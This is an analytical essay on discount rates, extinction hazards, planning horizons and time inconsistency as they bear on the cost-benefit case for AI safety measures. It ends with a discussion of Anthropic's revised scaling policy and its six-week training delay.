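| Who decides | Weight on next year | Weight if the population is constant | Discount rate at h = 0.1% | Discount rate at h = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | (1 − h)(1 − m) | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 1.1% | 2.1% |
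| Family that counts all its members equally | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − h | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| "Selfish gene" | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − h)(1 − m)^(1−α) | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − h | 0.1% | 1.1% |

A selfish individual has no reason to care whether everyone else dies too, so h and m count equally. A family that cares about its descendants can count a birth as making up for a death, because someone will still be there to enjoy what the family has saved, but no birth can make up for extinction. In the "selfish gene" row, the decision-maker values only copies of a person's genes. A child carries about half of them, so births offset deaths only in part. The exponent α, here set to 0.5, measures how much of the genetic line each birth replaces.

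Learning that the hazard is 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent adds one percentage point to every rate in the table. This cuts the value of a constant future from 91 years of present welfare to 48 for the selfish individual, and from 1,000 years to 91 for the family and for society. People who care about later generations therefore have to revise their plans more than selfish people do.

This impatience comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. If everyone knew that humanity would end in a particular year, the individuals in Growiec and Prettner's model would discount the years before it only for their own chance of dying, and would give no weight to the years after it.

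Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction will focus more on the present and be less willing to pay for prevention, which raises the risk further. They say this may partly explain why countries spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI disasters, and they suggest binding international agreements as a remedy. But they observe that governments mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. If that is true, fear of extinction cannot be making governments impatient today. The argument is better read as a prediction of what might happen if governments took the danger seriously.

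Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, would lower the hazard, they can approve it and reduce their estimate of the danger at the same time.

This exception covers nearly every case that matters. Someone who thinks a safety programme will not reduce the risk has no reason to fund it at any discount rate. Someone who thinks it will work should use the lower hazard to value the future with the programme and the higher hazard to value the future without it. Using the higher hazard for both is the mistake that made the 16.7-year gain disappear. People may well make that mistake, but the paradox would then describe an error in their reasoning rather than a weaker incentive.

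### Which reductions lose value as danger rises?

Part of the paradox remains despite this objection. Preventing any one disaster gains less if humanity is likely to die out soon from something else. How much this weakens the case for prevention depends on how the preventive measure changes the risk.

A constant future is worth 1/(ρ + h), so reducing h by a small fixed amount gains 1/(ρ + h)² per unit of reduction, which falls as h rises. Reducing h by a small fraction gains that fraction times h/(ρ + h)², which rises with h until h equals ρ and then falls. Removing a one-off AI risk p just before launch gains p/(ρ + h), where h covers the remaining dangers. The table uses ρ = 1 percent.

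| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the hazard by 0.05 percentage points | h/(ρ + h)² | Gain from removing a one-off risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 years | 4.3 years | 8.3 | 9.1 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 1.3 years | 25 | 5 years |
| 3% | 25 years | 0.3 years | 18.8 | 2.5 years |

A policy that cuts the hazard h by 1 percent of its level gains one hundredth of the figure in the fourth column. When h is 1 percent, such a policy lowers it to 0.99 percent and gains 0.25 years.

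Growiec and Prettner's claim holds for policies that cut the hazard by a fixed amount. Asteroid defence, for example, removes the same small hazard however large the other dangers are. Many AI safety measures are more likely to reduce the hazard by a proportion. If a monitoring system catches half of all attempts by AI systems to cause a disaster, it prevents more disasters when there are more attempts. For such measures, greater danger strengthens the case for prevention until the hazard exceeds ρ.

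The turning point is higher when AI causes only part of the hazard. The value of cutting AI's hazard by a given proportion rises with that hazard until it equals ρ plus all the other hazards. With ρ at 1 percent and other hazards at 0.1 percent, AI's hazard would have to reach 1.1 percent a year, which is a 67 percent chance of extinction from AI within a century. Proportional safety measures become more valuable if we learn that AI is more dangerous, as long as its hazard is below that level, but less valuable if we learn that nuclear war is more dangerous.

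A one-off risk has no turning point. If the estimated risk from a launch rises from 5 to 20 percent, the gain from removing all of it quadruples. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1 percent of the value of the future, whether the risk starts at 5 percent or 50.

The timing of the sacrifice also matters. Suppose halving the hazard permanently requires everyone to give up some welfare in every later year. With ρ = 1 percent, the largest sacrifice worth making is 4.5 percent of yearly welfare if h is 0.1 percent, 25 percent if h is 1 percent, and 37.5 percent if h is 3 percent. The acceptable sacrifice keeps rising even after h passes ρ, because a higher hazard also makes people less likely to be alive to make the later sacrifices. The paradox is therefore a greater concern for research that people must fund up front than for a permanent safety rule that reduces welfare every year.

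High danger also favours measures that work quickly. Immediately halving a 3 percent hazard gains 15 years of present welfare, but halving it after thirty years gains only 4.5, since humanity may not last that long. At a 1 percent hazard, the same delay reduces the gain from 16.7 years to 9.1.

### Is prevention worth less if the danger never ends?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument without relying on impatience. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that Thorstad is arguing against the view that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything else people could do. Thorstad replies that if the risk is high and stays high, humanity will probably not last long, so people gain relatively little by surviving this century.

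The simplest version gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, r, with no pure time preference. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries.

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Gain from halving the risk in this century only | Gain from halving the risk for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 5 centuries |
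| 2% | 49 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 50 centuries |

Halving this century's risk is worth the same in both rows. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of survival much more than halving a 2 percent risk, but the future it protects is expected to be much shorter, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century. On these assumptions, cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

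Permanent cuts are worth ten times as much in the safer world. This agrees with the formula h/(ρ + h)², which becomes 1/h for a planner with no impatience (ρ = 0), so a proportional cut is worth less the higher h is. Thorstad also finds that letting each century be better than the last does not restore the case for overwhelming value, because a high risk makes humanity less likely to reach the best centuries.

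The usual reply is that the risk may be high only for a time. Suppose it is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Halving this century's risk then gains an expected 100 centuries, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Thorstad accepts that such a "time of perils" could make prevention overwhelmingly valuable, but finds the arguments for expecting one unconvincing. Settling other planets would do little to protect people from hostile AI or engineered diseases. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's work on growth, but new technology might create dangers faster than spending could remove them. *The discount rate is not zero* also calls it unrealistic to expect the risk to fall to zero, but accepts that people might learn to withstand natural threats such as asteroids.

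Thorstad sets aside AI itself, which may be the most important reason to expect a safer future. Larks, commenting on Harris's summary, objected to this omission because many people who expect the danger to pass think well-designed AI would protect humanity from other threats. Another commenter, titotal, called it wishful thinking to expect AI to keep every such risk near zero forever. Gerald Monroe added that a successful first launch would not end the danger, because AI systems might escape human control in any century.

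Wei Dai asked, conversely, what could keep the risk at 10 percent a century for ever. Once people had made nearly every possible invention, new technology would no longer surprise them, and they could build defences against the known threats. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or none that people could afford, and Wei Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20 percent.

Nobody can tell from present evidence whether the risk of extinction will fall after this century, but the case for prevention does not depend on knowing. If the risk is 20 percent this century, and there is only a 10 percent chance that it will later fall to 0.1 percent a century rather than stay at 20 percent, halving this century's risk adds about 10 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad's estimate of half a century holds only if we are almost certain that the risk will stay high.

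The dispute matters far less to an impatient planner. In the previous section's two cases, the yearly hazard either stays at 1 percent or drops to 0.01 percent after fifty years. If ρ is zero, removing a one-off AI risk of 10 percent today is worth 10 years of present welfare in the first case and about 610 in the second. If ρ is 1 percent, it is worth 5 years in the first case and 6.8 in the second.

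## How far ahead should a model look, and what should it put at the end?

Most of the sums so far run for ever, but many working models stop at a date. The last year a model counts explicitly is its planning horizon, and the lump sum it assigns to everything afterwards is its terminal value. Either can decide whether a risky launch of AI passes the cost-benefit test.

### A cut-off date is a hidden discount rate

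A modeller can set ρ to zero on principle and still discount the future heavily by stopping the model early. If the model stops at year 100 and puts nothing after it, welfare in year 99 has full weight and welfare in year 101 has none. A constant flow of welfare is then worth 100 years of present welfare, the same as a flow that lasts for ever with a ρ of 1 percent. In general, a cut-off after H years gives a constant flow the same total value as a discount rate of 1/H with no cut-off.

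How much a cut-off leaves out depends on the total discount rate, which is ρ plus any extinction hazard, minus population growth.

| Total rate | Share of a constant flow's value beyond year 100 | Years needed to count 99 percent of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 4,605 |
| 1% | 37% | 461 |
| 3% | 5% | 154 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 92 |

At 5 percent, a model of the next century misses almost nothing. At 0.1 percent, it misses nearly everything that extinction would destroy.

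### A ten-year head start

Suppose AI could arrive ten years sooner than it otherwise would. Welfare would be 20 percent higher during those ten years and the same as without the head start from then on, but the early launch carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. Set yearly welfare without the head start at 1, and ρ at zero. Over H years (at least ten), waiting is worth H, and launching early is worth

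0.95 × (H + 2).

Launching early is better if H is below 38. It scores 30.4 against 30 for the alternative in a model that stops at year 30, but 49.4 against 50 in one that stops at year 50. Both models make the same assumptions about AI. The result changes because the benefit is complete by year 10, while each further year counted adds to the loss from extinction.

If the planner discounts and there is no cut-off, launching early passes when

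0.95 × [1 + 0.2 × (1 − exp(−10ρ))] > 1,

which requires a ρ above about 3.05 percent. With both a discount rate and a cut-off, the two work together:

| ρ | Launching early passes if the model stops before |
|---|---|
| 0 | year 38 |
| 1% | year 45 |
| 2% | year 58 |
| 3% | year 140 |
| 3.1% | any year |

In the 3 percent row, the years after year 140 hold only 1.5 percent of the value of the future, but including them reverses the decision because the two options are so close. The common rule of thumb that a modeller can stop once the remaining years hold little value can therefore give the wrong decision.

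A short horizon favours whatever pays off early, so it can make a planner too cautious about gambling on AI when the benefits arrive slowly. In the version of Jones's model where AI halves a 1 percent death rate and the number of births stays fixed, the population takes centuries to approach its new level. If longer lives are the only benefit counted and ρ is zero, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 10 percent when the model stops at year 50, 18 percent at year 100, 39 percent at year 500 and 50 percent with no cut-off.

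### What to put after the last year

A terminal value is supposed to account for the years after a model's explicit horizon. If the model of the head start counts 30 years explicitly, the modeller might add nothing for later years, or assume that welfare stays constant for ever. Two other options in the table assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year after year 30, either until it has doubled or for ever.

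| Terminal value | Highest acceptable risk, ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% | Lowest ρ at which a 5 percent risk passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | any |
| Steady state for ever | 1.9% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 3.05% |
| Growth up to a limit | 1.2% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 3.48% |
| Growth for ever | 0 | 4.1% | 6.9% | 3.55% |

At 3 and 5 percent, replacing zero with a steady state makes by far the largest difference, and the choice between a limit and endless growth matters little. At 1 percent, assuming endless growth instead of a limit means accepting no risk rather than a small one, because growth then cancels the discounting completely. In Jones's case with ρ minus the birth rate at −0.45 percent, only deaths keep the total finite. A planner who counted average rather than total welfare would ignore population growth and use the steady-state row throughout.

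Endless growth at a constant rate is also physically impossible. At 1 percent a year, the population would multiply by about 10⁴³ in 10,000 years. A commenter on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, a forum summary by the economist Matt Clancy, points out that the speed of light limits the growth of available resources to roughly the cube of time. With growth that slow, any positive ρ gives a finite total. A population limit is therefore the more defensible assumption, though nobody knows what the limit would be.

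The analyst has to multiply any terminal value by the chance that humanity survives to receive it. If both options get the same lump sum regardless of extinction, it cancels in the comparison, and the answer is the same as with a terminal value of zero.

The end date may also depend on the policy. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a burst of progress that puts all of civilisation a year ahead. Suppose yearly welfare rises steadily from 1 today to 2 in a century, when humanity ends. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the end date, the burst replaces a year at about 1 with an extra year at about 2, a gain of one year of present welfare. If humanity instead ends when it reaches some fatal invention, the burst also makes the end come a year sooner. People then skip a year at today's level without gaining one at the end, a loss of one year of present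 welfare.

This loss doesn't show up in models with an endless future, because there is always another year to bring forward. Pure time preference can hide it too: at a ρ of 3 percent, even the burst that brings extinction a year closer looks like a gain of 0.2 years, because people reach the better years sooner. Whether faster AI progress is good can therefore depend on what eventually ends humanity, which few economic models specify.

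### What happens as ρ approaches zero

With no cut-off and no discounting, a constant flow of 1 a year and a constant flow of 2 a year both add up to infinity. The usual sum ranks them as equal, although the second is better in every year.

Infinite totals can appear even at a positive ρ. With steady growth, welfare in Growiec and Prettner's model is finite only if ρ > (1 − γ)g. This always holds when γ is above 1. With γ = 0.7 and 30 percent growth from AI, ρ has to exceed 9 percent. Growiec and Prettner report that at a ρ of 1 to 5 percent, only the AI future has infinite value, so the planner accepts any immediate extinction risk short of certainty. Such an extreme recommendation is more a sign that the sum has failed to converge than evidence about AI. At 0.2 percent, the future without AI also has infinite value, and the model gives no answer.

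Even if we know that humanity will end, the expected length of its future can be infinite. Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that this can happen if the extinction hazard is constant but we are unsure how low it is. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 percent a year. The expected number of years of survival is then 288 within the next thousand years, 979 within the next million and 1,670 within the next billion, and it grows without limit as the horizon extends.

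**Overtaking.** One remedy is to compare running totals. Option x is better than option y if there is some date T after which x's running total is always higher:

Σ xᵢ > Σ yᵢ, summing from year 1 to year t, for every t > T.

In the example, waiting overtakes the head start at year 38 and stays ahead, so waiting is better. This method satisfies two principles that an undiscounted sum was meant to capture. Making any year better without making another worse is always an improvement, and swapping welfare levels among a finite number of years makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

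*Treating the Future Equally* examines a standard model of saving without discounting. It shows that, under two fairly general conditions, the best plan for a finite horizon approaches the plan that is best over an infinite horizon under the overtaking criterion as the finite horizon lengthens. A modeller can therefore extend the horizon until the plan stops changing much, instead of relying on a single end date.

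The drawback is that some options can't be ranked against each other. If one stream is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and another is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, the stream with the larger running total changes every year. Ord cites proofs that any ranking that obeys both principles either leaves some pairs unranked or relies on the axiom of choice, in which case nobody can write the full ranking down.

A more practical problem with overtaking is that its verdicts are extreme. In the example, waiting ranks above the head start at any positive risk. At a risk of one in a million, waiting takes about two million years to pull ahead, but it does. Ord proposes using hyperreals, which include infinite numbers, to tell such totals apart. If ω is the value of 1 a year for ever, the head start is worth 0.95 × (ω + 2). That is infinitely less than the ω from waiting, so the verdict is just as extreme. Ord's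 best guess is that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand of people, not in the method of adding up welfare.

**A small positive rate**, say a ρ of 0.1 percent, gives a constant flow a finite total and lets the model rank any two options with finite totals. But the result then depends on a number chosen for convenience. In the example, lowering ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 percent lowers the highest acceptable risk from about 0.2 to 0.02 percent. If the rate stands for a real extinction hazard, modellers can use evidence to debate its size; otherwise, they are choosing the acceptable risk themselves when they choose the rate.

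**Bounded utility.** A ceiling on each year's welfare cannot make an endless undiscounted sum finite, but a ceiling on the value of the whole future can. For instance, a total of X years of present welfare might be worth

100 × (1 − exp(−X/100)).

The first century is then worth 63 and everything after it is worth 37, the same split as with a ρ of 1 percent. Later welfare counts for less here because so much welfare has already been enjoyed, not because of its date, so the planner has to decide whether past generations have used up part of the ceiling. Ord objects that the remedy changes our values in ordinary finite cases, since an extra happy life is worth less when many others exist. The remedy also doesn't justify the head start, because a future that would otherwise last for ever is already worth 100, and two more years add nothing to offset the risk.

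### When the discount rate and the horizon both drop out

Some comparisons avoid all these choices. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, generalises the cancellation in Jones's simpler model.

Let u(t) be the welfare of a representative person in year t, n(t) the population, S(t) the chance of surviving to year t after any launch, and d(t) the weight given to that year. The value of the future is

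V = ∫ S(t) d(t) n(t) u(t) dt.

Now suppose a technology multiplies u(t) by the same factor k at every date, and humanity survives its launch with probability s. The technology is worth s × k × V, so the planner should go ahead if

s > 1/k.

V has gone, and everything inside it has gone too. The rule holds for any pattern of weights, population and later extinction risk, on three conditions:

- The improvement is by the same proportion in every year, including years covered by a terminal value.
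- The choice changes neither the population path, nor the later chance of survival, nor the weights.
- V is positive and finite.

The weights need not come from a discount rate. A cut-off date is just a d(t) that drops to zero, so the rule holds for every horizon as well. If the 20 percent improvement in the example were permanent instead of lasting ten years, k would be 1.2 and the highest acceptable risk one in six:

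| Model stops after (ρ = 0) | Highest acceptable risk, ten-year gain | Highest acceptable risk, permanent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 years | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 16.7% |

Even the requirement that V be finite matters less than it seems, because overtaking gives the same one-in-six answer for an endless undiscounted future.

Few real AI policies meet the other conditions. Longer lives change the population, and a continuing hazard changes later survival. A permanent doubling of consumption also fails them if people would have grown richer anyway. With Jones's values for welfare and γ = 2, the gain from doubling consumption would account for 7.7 percent of welfare today but only 2.7 percent after fifty years of ordinary 2 percent growth, so ρ matters again.

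The rule can also sound reckless, because it would justify a 90 percent risk of extinction for a technology that made life ten times better. Ord finds this disconcerting, but notes that the only alternative in this comparison is never having the technology. Choosing when to launch is a different comparison, and it does depend on discounting.

### Discounting because the model may stop working

A modeller may believe that future people matter equally and will probably exist, yet doubt that the model provides useful information about them. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) bases its discount rate on this doubt. The report weighs the health and income gains from a year of scientific research against the danger that the research brings engineered pandemics sooner.

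Clancy assumes a constant 98 percent chance each year that the world stays in its current "epistemic regime", in which past trends are still a guide to the effects of policy. This gives a discount rate of about 2 percent, the rounded sum of a 1.6 percent yearly chance of transformative AI, a 0.3 percent chance of a major economic break and a 0.08 percent chance of extinction from causes other than AI. (One heading in Clancy's report calls 98 percent the chance of leaving the regime, but the definition and formulas show it is the chance of staying.)

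Most of this rate therefore reflects neither impatience nor a forecast that humanity will end. Clancy counts welfare after the break in full, but assumes that it would be the same with or without the extra year of science. It therefore cancels from the comparison, so the modeller doesn't have to estimate it.

The rate depends heavily on forecasts about AI, which have changed. Clancy's 1.6 percent implies a 27.5 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecast gives roughly even odds of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. Even odds of a break within two years would mean a rate of about 29 percent a year, and the model would apply for only three or four years on average. Since research takes many years to raise incomes and save lives, the model would leave out nearly all its benefits.

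The cancellation also fails once science can cause extinction, because extinction would destroy any welfare beyond the break. Clancy then has to supply a terminal value, and asks how large it must be before an extra year of science does more harm than good. The estimates of danger come from a forecasting tournament. Forecasts from superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, imply a yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics of 0.00016 percent, while those from biosecurity specialists imply 0.02286 percent.

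In Clancy's more realistic model of health, using the specialists' figures, the other net benefits of a year of science are worth about eight days of the world's present welfare. A 0.02286 percent chance of losing 95 years of that welfare is an expected loss of about eight days, so 95 years is the break-even value. Clancy converts this and the matching superforecaster figure into discount rates, assuming a constant population and 1 percent income growth. The same formula gives the other two rates in the table.

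| Forecast of risk | Model of health | Break-even value of the future after the break, in years of present world welfare | Discount rate that gives this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Simple | 90,964 | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters | Realistic | 18,967 | 0.05% |
| Specialists | Simple | 472 | 0.45% |
| Specialists | Realistic | 95 | 1.4% |

A planner who discounts the later future at a lower rate than the one in the last column should prefer to pause science for a year. The choice of forecast matters more than the choice of health model, but neither is enough to decide whether to pause without a terminal value.

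Clancy offers several ways to think about that value. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that about 10 billion people would live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. That would put the value above the specialists' break-evens and perhaps below the superforecasters'. Making everyone ten times richer would only roughly double the value of each year in Clancy's model. But a one-in-a-trillion chance that a population a billion times larger than today's lasts a billion years would add a million years of present world welfare, more than any figure in the table. So a terminal value can depend almost entirely on a scenario that most modellers would leave out.

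Readers of Clancy's forum summary objected to using a constant discount rate to account for our ignorance about the future. We know much less about the world in ten years than about the world today, but hardly less about the year 1,000,010 than about the year 1,000,000. Extinction is also unusual because its distant effects are fairly predictable. If humanity dies out, there will be no human welfare in a million years. Clancy's rate suits the effects of a research grant, which become harder to predict over time, much better than it suits extinction.

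One commenter proposed a falling discount rate instead, with 1 percent for a few years, 0.1 percent for a few hundred and 0.01 percent for a few thousand. If the first two periods last 10 and 300 years and the lowest rate then continues forever, a constant flow of welfare is worth about 6,900 undiscounted years of it, and 96 percent of that value comes from the final period. That is easily enough to favour the pause on the specialists' forecasts, but not on the superforecasters'.

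## Why might governments and companies abandon long-term AI safety commitments?

A discount rate that falls with distance into the future, like the one Clancy's commenter proposed, can lead people to abandon their plans if they restart the schedule each time they revisit a decision. A cost thirty years away gets a low rate today and a high one when it is due, so people may then reject a plan they had judged best in advance, even though they have learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. AI safety measures are especially vulnerable to it because their costs usually come before their benefits.

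### Present bias

The usual model of this behaviour comes from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who in 1968 described a generation that cares more about itself than about all later ones. David Laibson later applied it to individuals. At any date, the decision-maker values a plan at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is welfare now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are welfare in later periods. The factor δ captures ordinary discounting and equals exp(−ρ) if a period is one year. The factor β, between 0 and 1, measures present bias, which is extra weight on the immediate present beyond what a constant discount rate implies. A lower β means a stronger bias.

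Suppose a pause in AI development lowers welfare by 6 units when it starts and raises it by 10 later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so there is no other discounting. While the pause is still in the future, β shrinks both the loss and the gain, and the plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. On the day the pause is due, β shrinks only the gain, and the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so the planner cancels it.

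With these values, the same thing happens to any pause whose benefit is between one and two times its cost. The planner may also postpone the pause instead of cancelling it, since starting today is worth −1 but starting next year is worth +2. The calculation will be the same next year, so the planner may postpone the pause again.

A high ρ does not have this effect. If the benefit comes ten years after the cost and ρ is a constant 6 percent, the pause is worth −0.5 when it is due and −0.3 ten years earlier. Both values are negative, so the planner never promises the pause.

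### Three reasons to cancel the same pause

A planner without present bias might also cancel the pause if researchers found that it would do only half as much good as they had hoped, or if there were a 50% chance that a rival would make it useless by launching an equally dangerous system in the meantime. In this example, both cases give the same number as present bias does.

| Why the planner cancels | Value when the pause is due | What would change the decision |
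|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | A cost for cancelling |
| New evidence halves the benefit | 5 − 6 = −1 | Nothing should, unless the evidence is wrong |
| Even odds that a rival launches anyway | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | An agreement that stops the rival |

Outsiders can't tell from a broken promise alone whether the planner was responding to a rival or had a strong present bias. One clue is what the planner knew at the start. If everyone expected fierce competition when they made the promise, competition alone is a weak excuse for dropping it. Another clue is whether the planner would pause if the rival did. A planner under pressure from a rival would agree, while one with a strong present bias would find another reason to delay the pause.

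### Groups that change their minds when no member does

A group can be inconsistent even if each member discounts at a constant rate. One example is a committee that gives equal weight to the views of its two members, one with a discount rate of 1 percent and the other with 5 percent.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Committee's average | Committee's yearly rate at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
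| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.1% |

As in Weitzman's averaging argument, the committee's rate falls towards the lower of its two members' rates. Suppose a safety programme costs 6 and brings 10 twenty years later. Ten years before the programme is due, the patient member values it at +1.98 and the impatient one at −1.41. The average is +0.29, so the committee approves it. When the programme is due, the values are +2.19 and −2.32. The average is now −0.07, so the committee cancels it, although neither member has switched sides.

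The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that if people discount at different rates, any method of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent, unless it lets one person decide for everyone or rejects options that everyone prefers. In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

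The committee could avoid this problem by fixing each member's influence at the first meeting and never resetting it. After fifty years, though, the impatient member's opinion would carry only 14 percent as much weight as the patient one's, and few democracies would accept that. Weitzman's own case is less troublesome because later evidence can show which interest rate was right, whereas no evidence can settle a disagreement between people who care about the future to different degrees.

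### Do voters reward preparation?

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

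Elections also affect the timing of public investment. Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund studied 80 democracies from 1975 to 2012 and found that public investment grew fastest about two years before an election. Its growth then slowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for each year closer to the election. The effect is modest, and part of it may come from governments starting projects early so that they finish before the vote.

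Neither result proves that voters are impatient, because a relief cheque is also easier to see than flood damage that was prevented. In a survey experiment, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2012) found that Americans gave less support to policies with delayed benefits, mostly because they doubted that the benefits would arrive or that later politicians would keep their word. They found little sign of pure impatience. If this holds for AI, a history of broken safety promises would make voters less willing to pay for new ones.

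Voters reward governments even less for preparing for an AI catastrophe than for preparing for floods. Floods come back, so voters can eventually compare a town that built defences with one that did not. Human extinction would allow no such comparison and would leave no voters to punish a government that had failed to prepare.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make dangerous weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old policy included a commitment to pause development.

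In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these promises. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly provide the strictest safeguards by itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

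Anthropic attributes its policy change partly to new evidence and partly to competition, and its new commitments fit the second reason. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay development for safety if it has a clear lead, meaning that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, or if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk. The timing also counts against simple present bias, which would lead a company to abandon a commitment when it came due. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching its most demanding levels, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race on, had not yet arisen.

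Anthropic already knew about competition before 2026. It acknowledges that it knew from the beginning that it might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone, and that it had hoped governments would be helping by then. By 2026 it had learned that they were not. It could have written that condition into the original promise, and many people did not realise that there was one. The employee who led the rewrite concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong reports that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times.

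Some smaller changes look more like present bias. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question did not warrant the protection. In May 2026, ten days before the target date for a set of ambitious security research projects, Anthropic moved the date to the end of September to put the resources into another safety goal, according to its log of changes. A present-biased planner would make late changes like these, but people also tend to examine a requirement closely only when they are about to apply it. Some goals also survive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

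The two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay may be rare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual and short. The promise also lapses once Anthropic itself no longer believes it has a significant lead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

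### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to slow AI development and described steps Anthropic was already taking. One was to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explains, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

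Anthropic's delay had already begun when the company announced it. It is more credible than a promise to pause next year because Anthropic was already bearing the cost. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei would extend the delay in January "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". That promise is harder to keep, because the company will again be judging its own progress, and will be doing so when waiting longer costs the most.

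Delaying a training run by six weeks to work on security may postpone dangerous AI very little, because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and three days is less than 1 percent of a year. However, the estimate covers only the pace of AI progress, and the six weeks of security work could still be valuable if it stopped someone from stealing the model.

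Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The next table shows how much these waiting periods would delay three milestones in the AI Futures Project's model if companies kept to them throughout.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
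|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* explains that the effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 14-day wait is also easy to abandon. Anthropic adopts it "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), so the company could end it without breaking its word.

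Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have moved them. If the delay cost the company little, it is weak evidence that the company would accept an expensive one.

### What could make a promise last?

In the pause example, a penalty for cancelling would make the planner carry out the pause. Pausing is worth −1 on the due date, so any immediate penalty above 1 is enough. But a very large penalty would also force the planner to pause even after learning that pausing would be useless.

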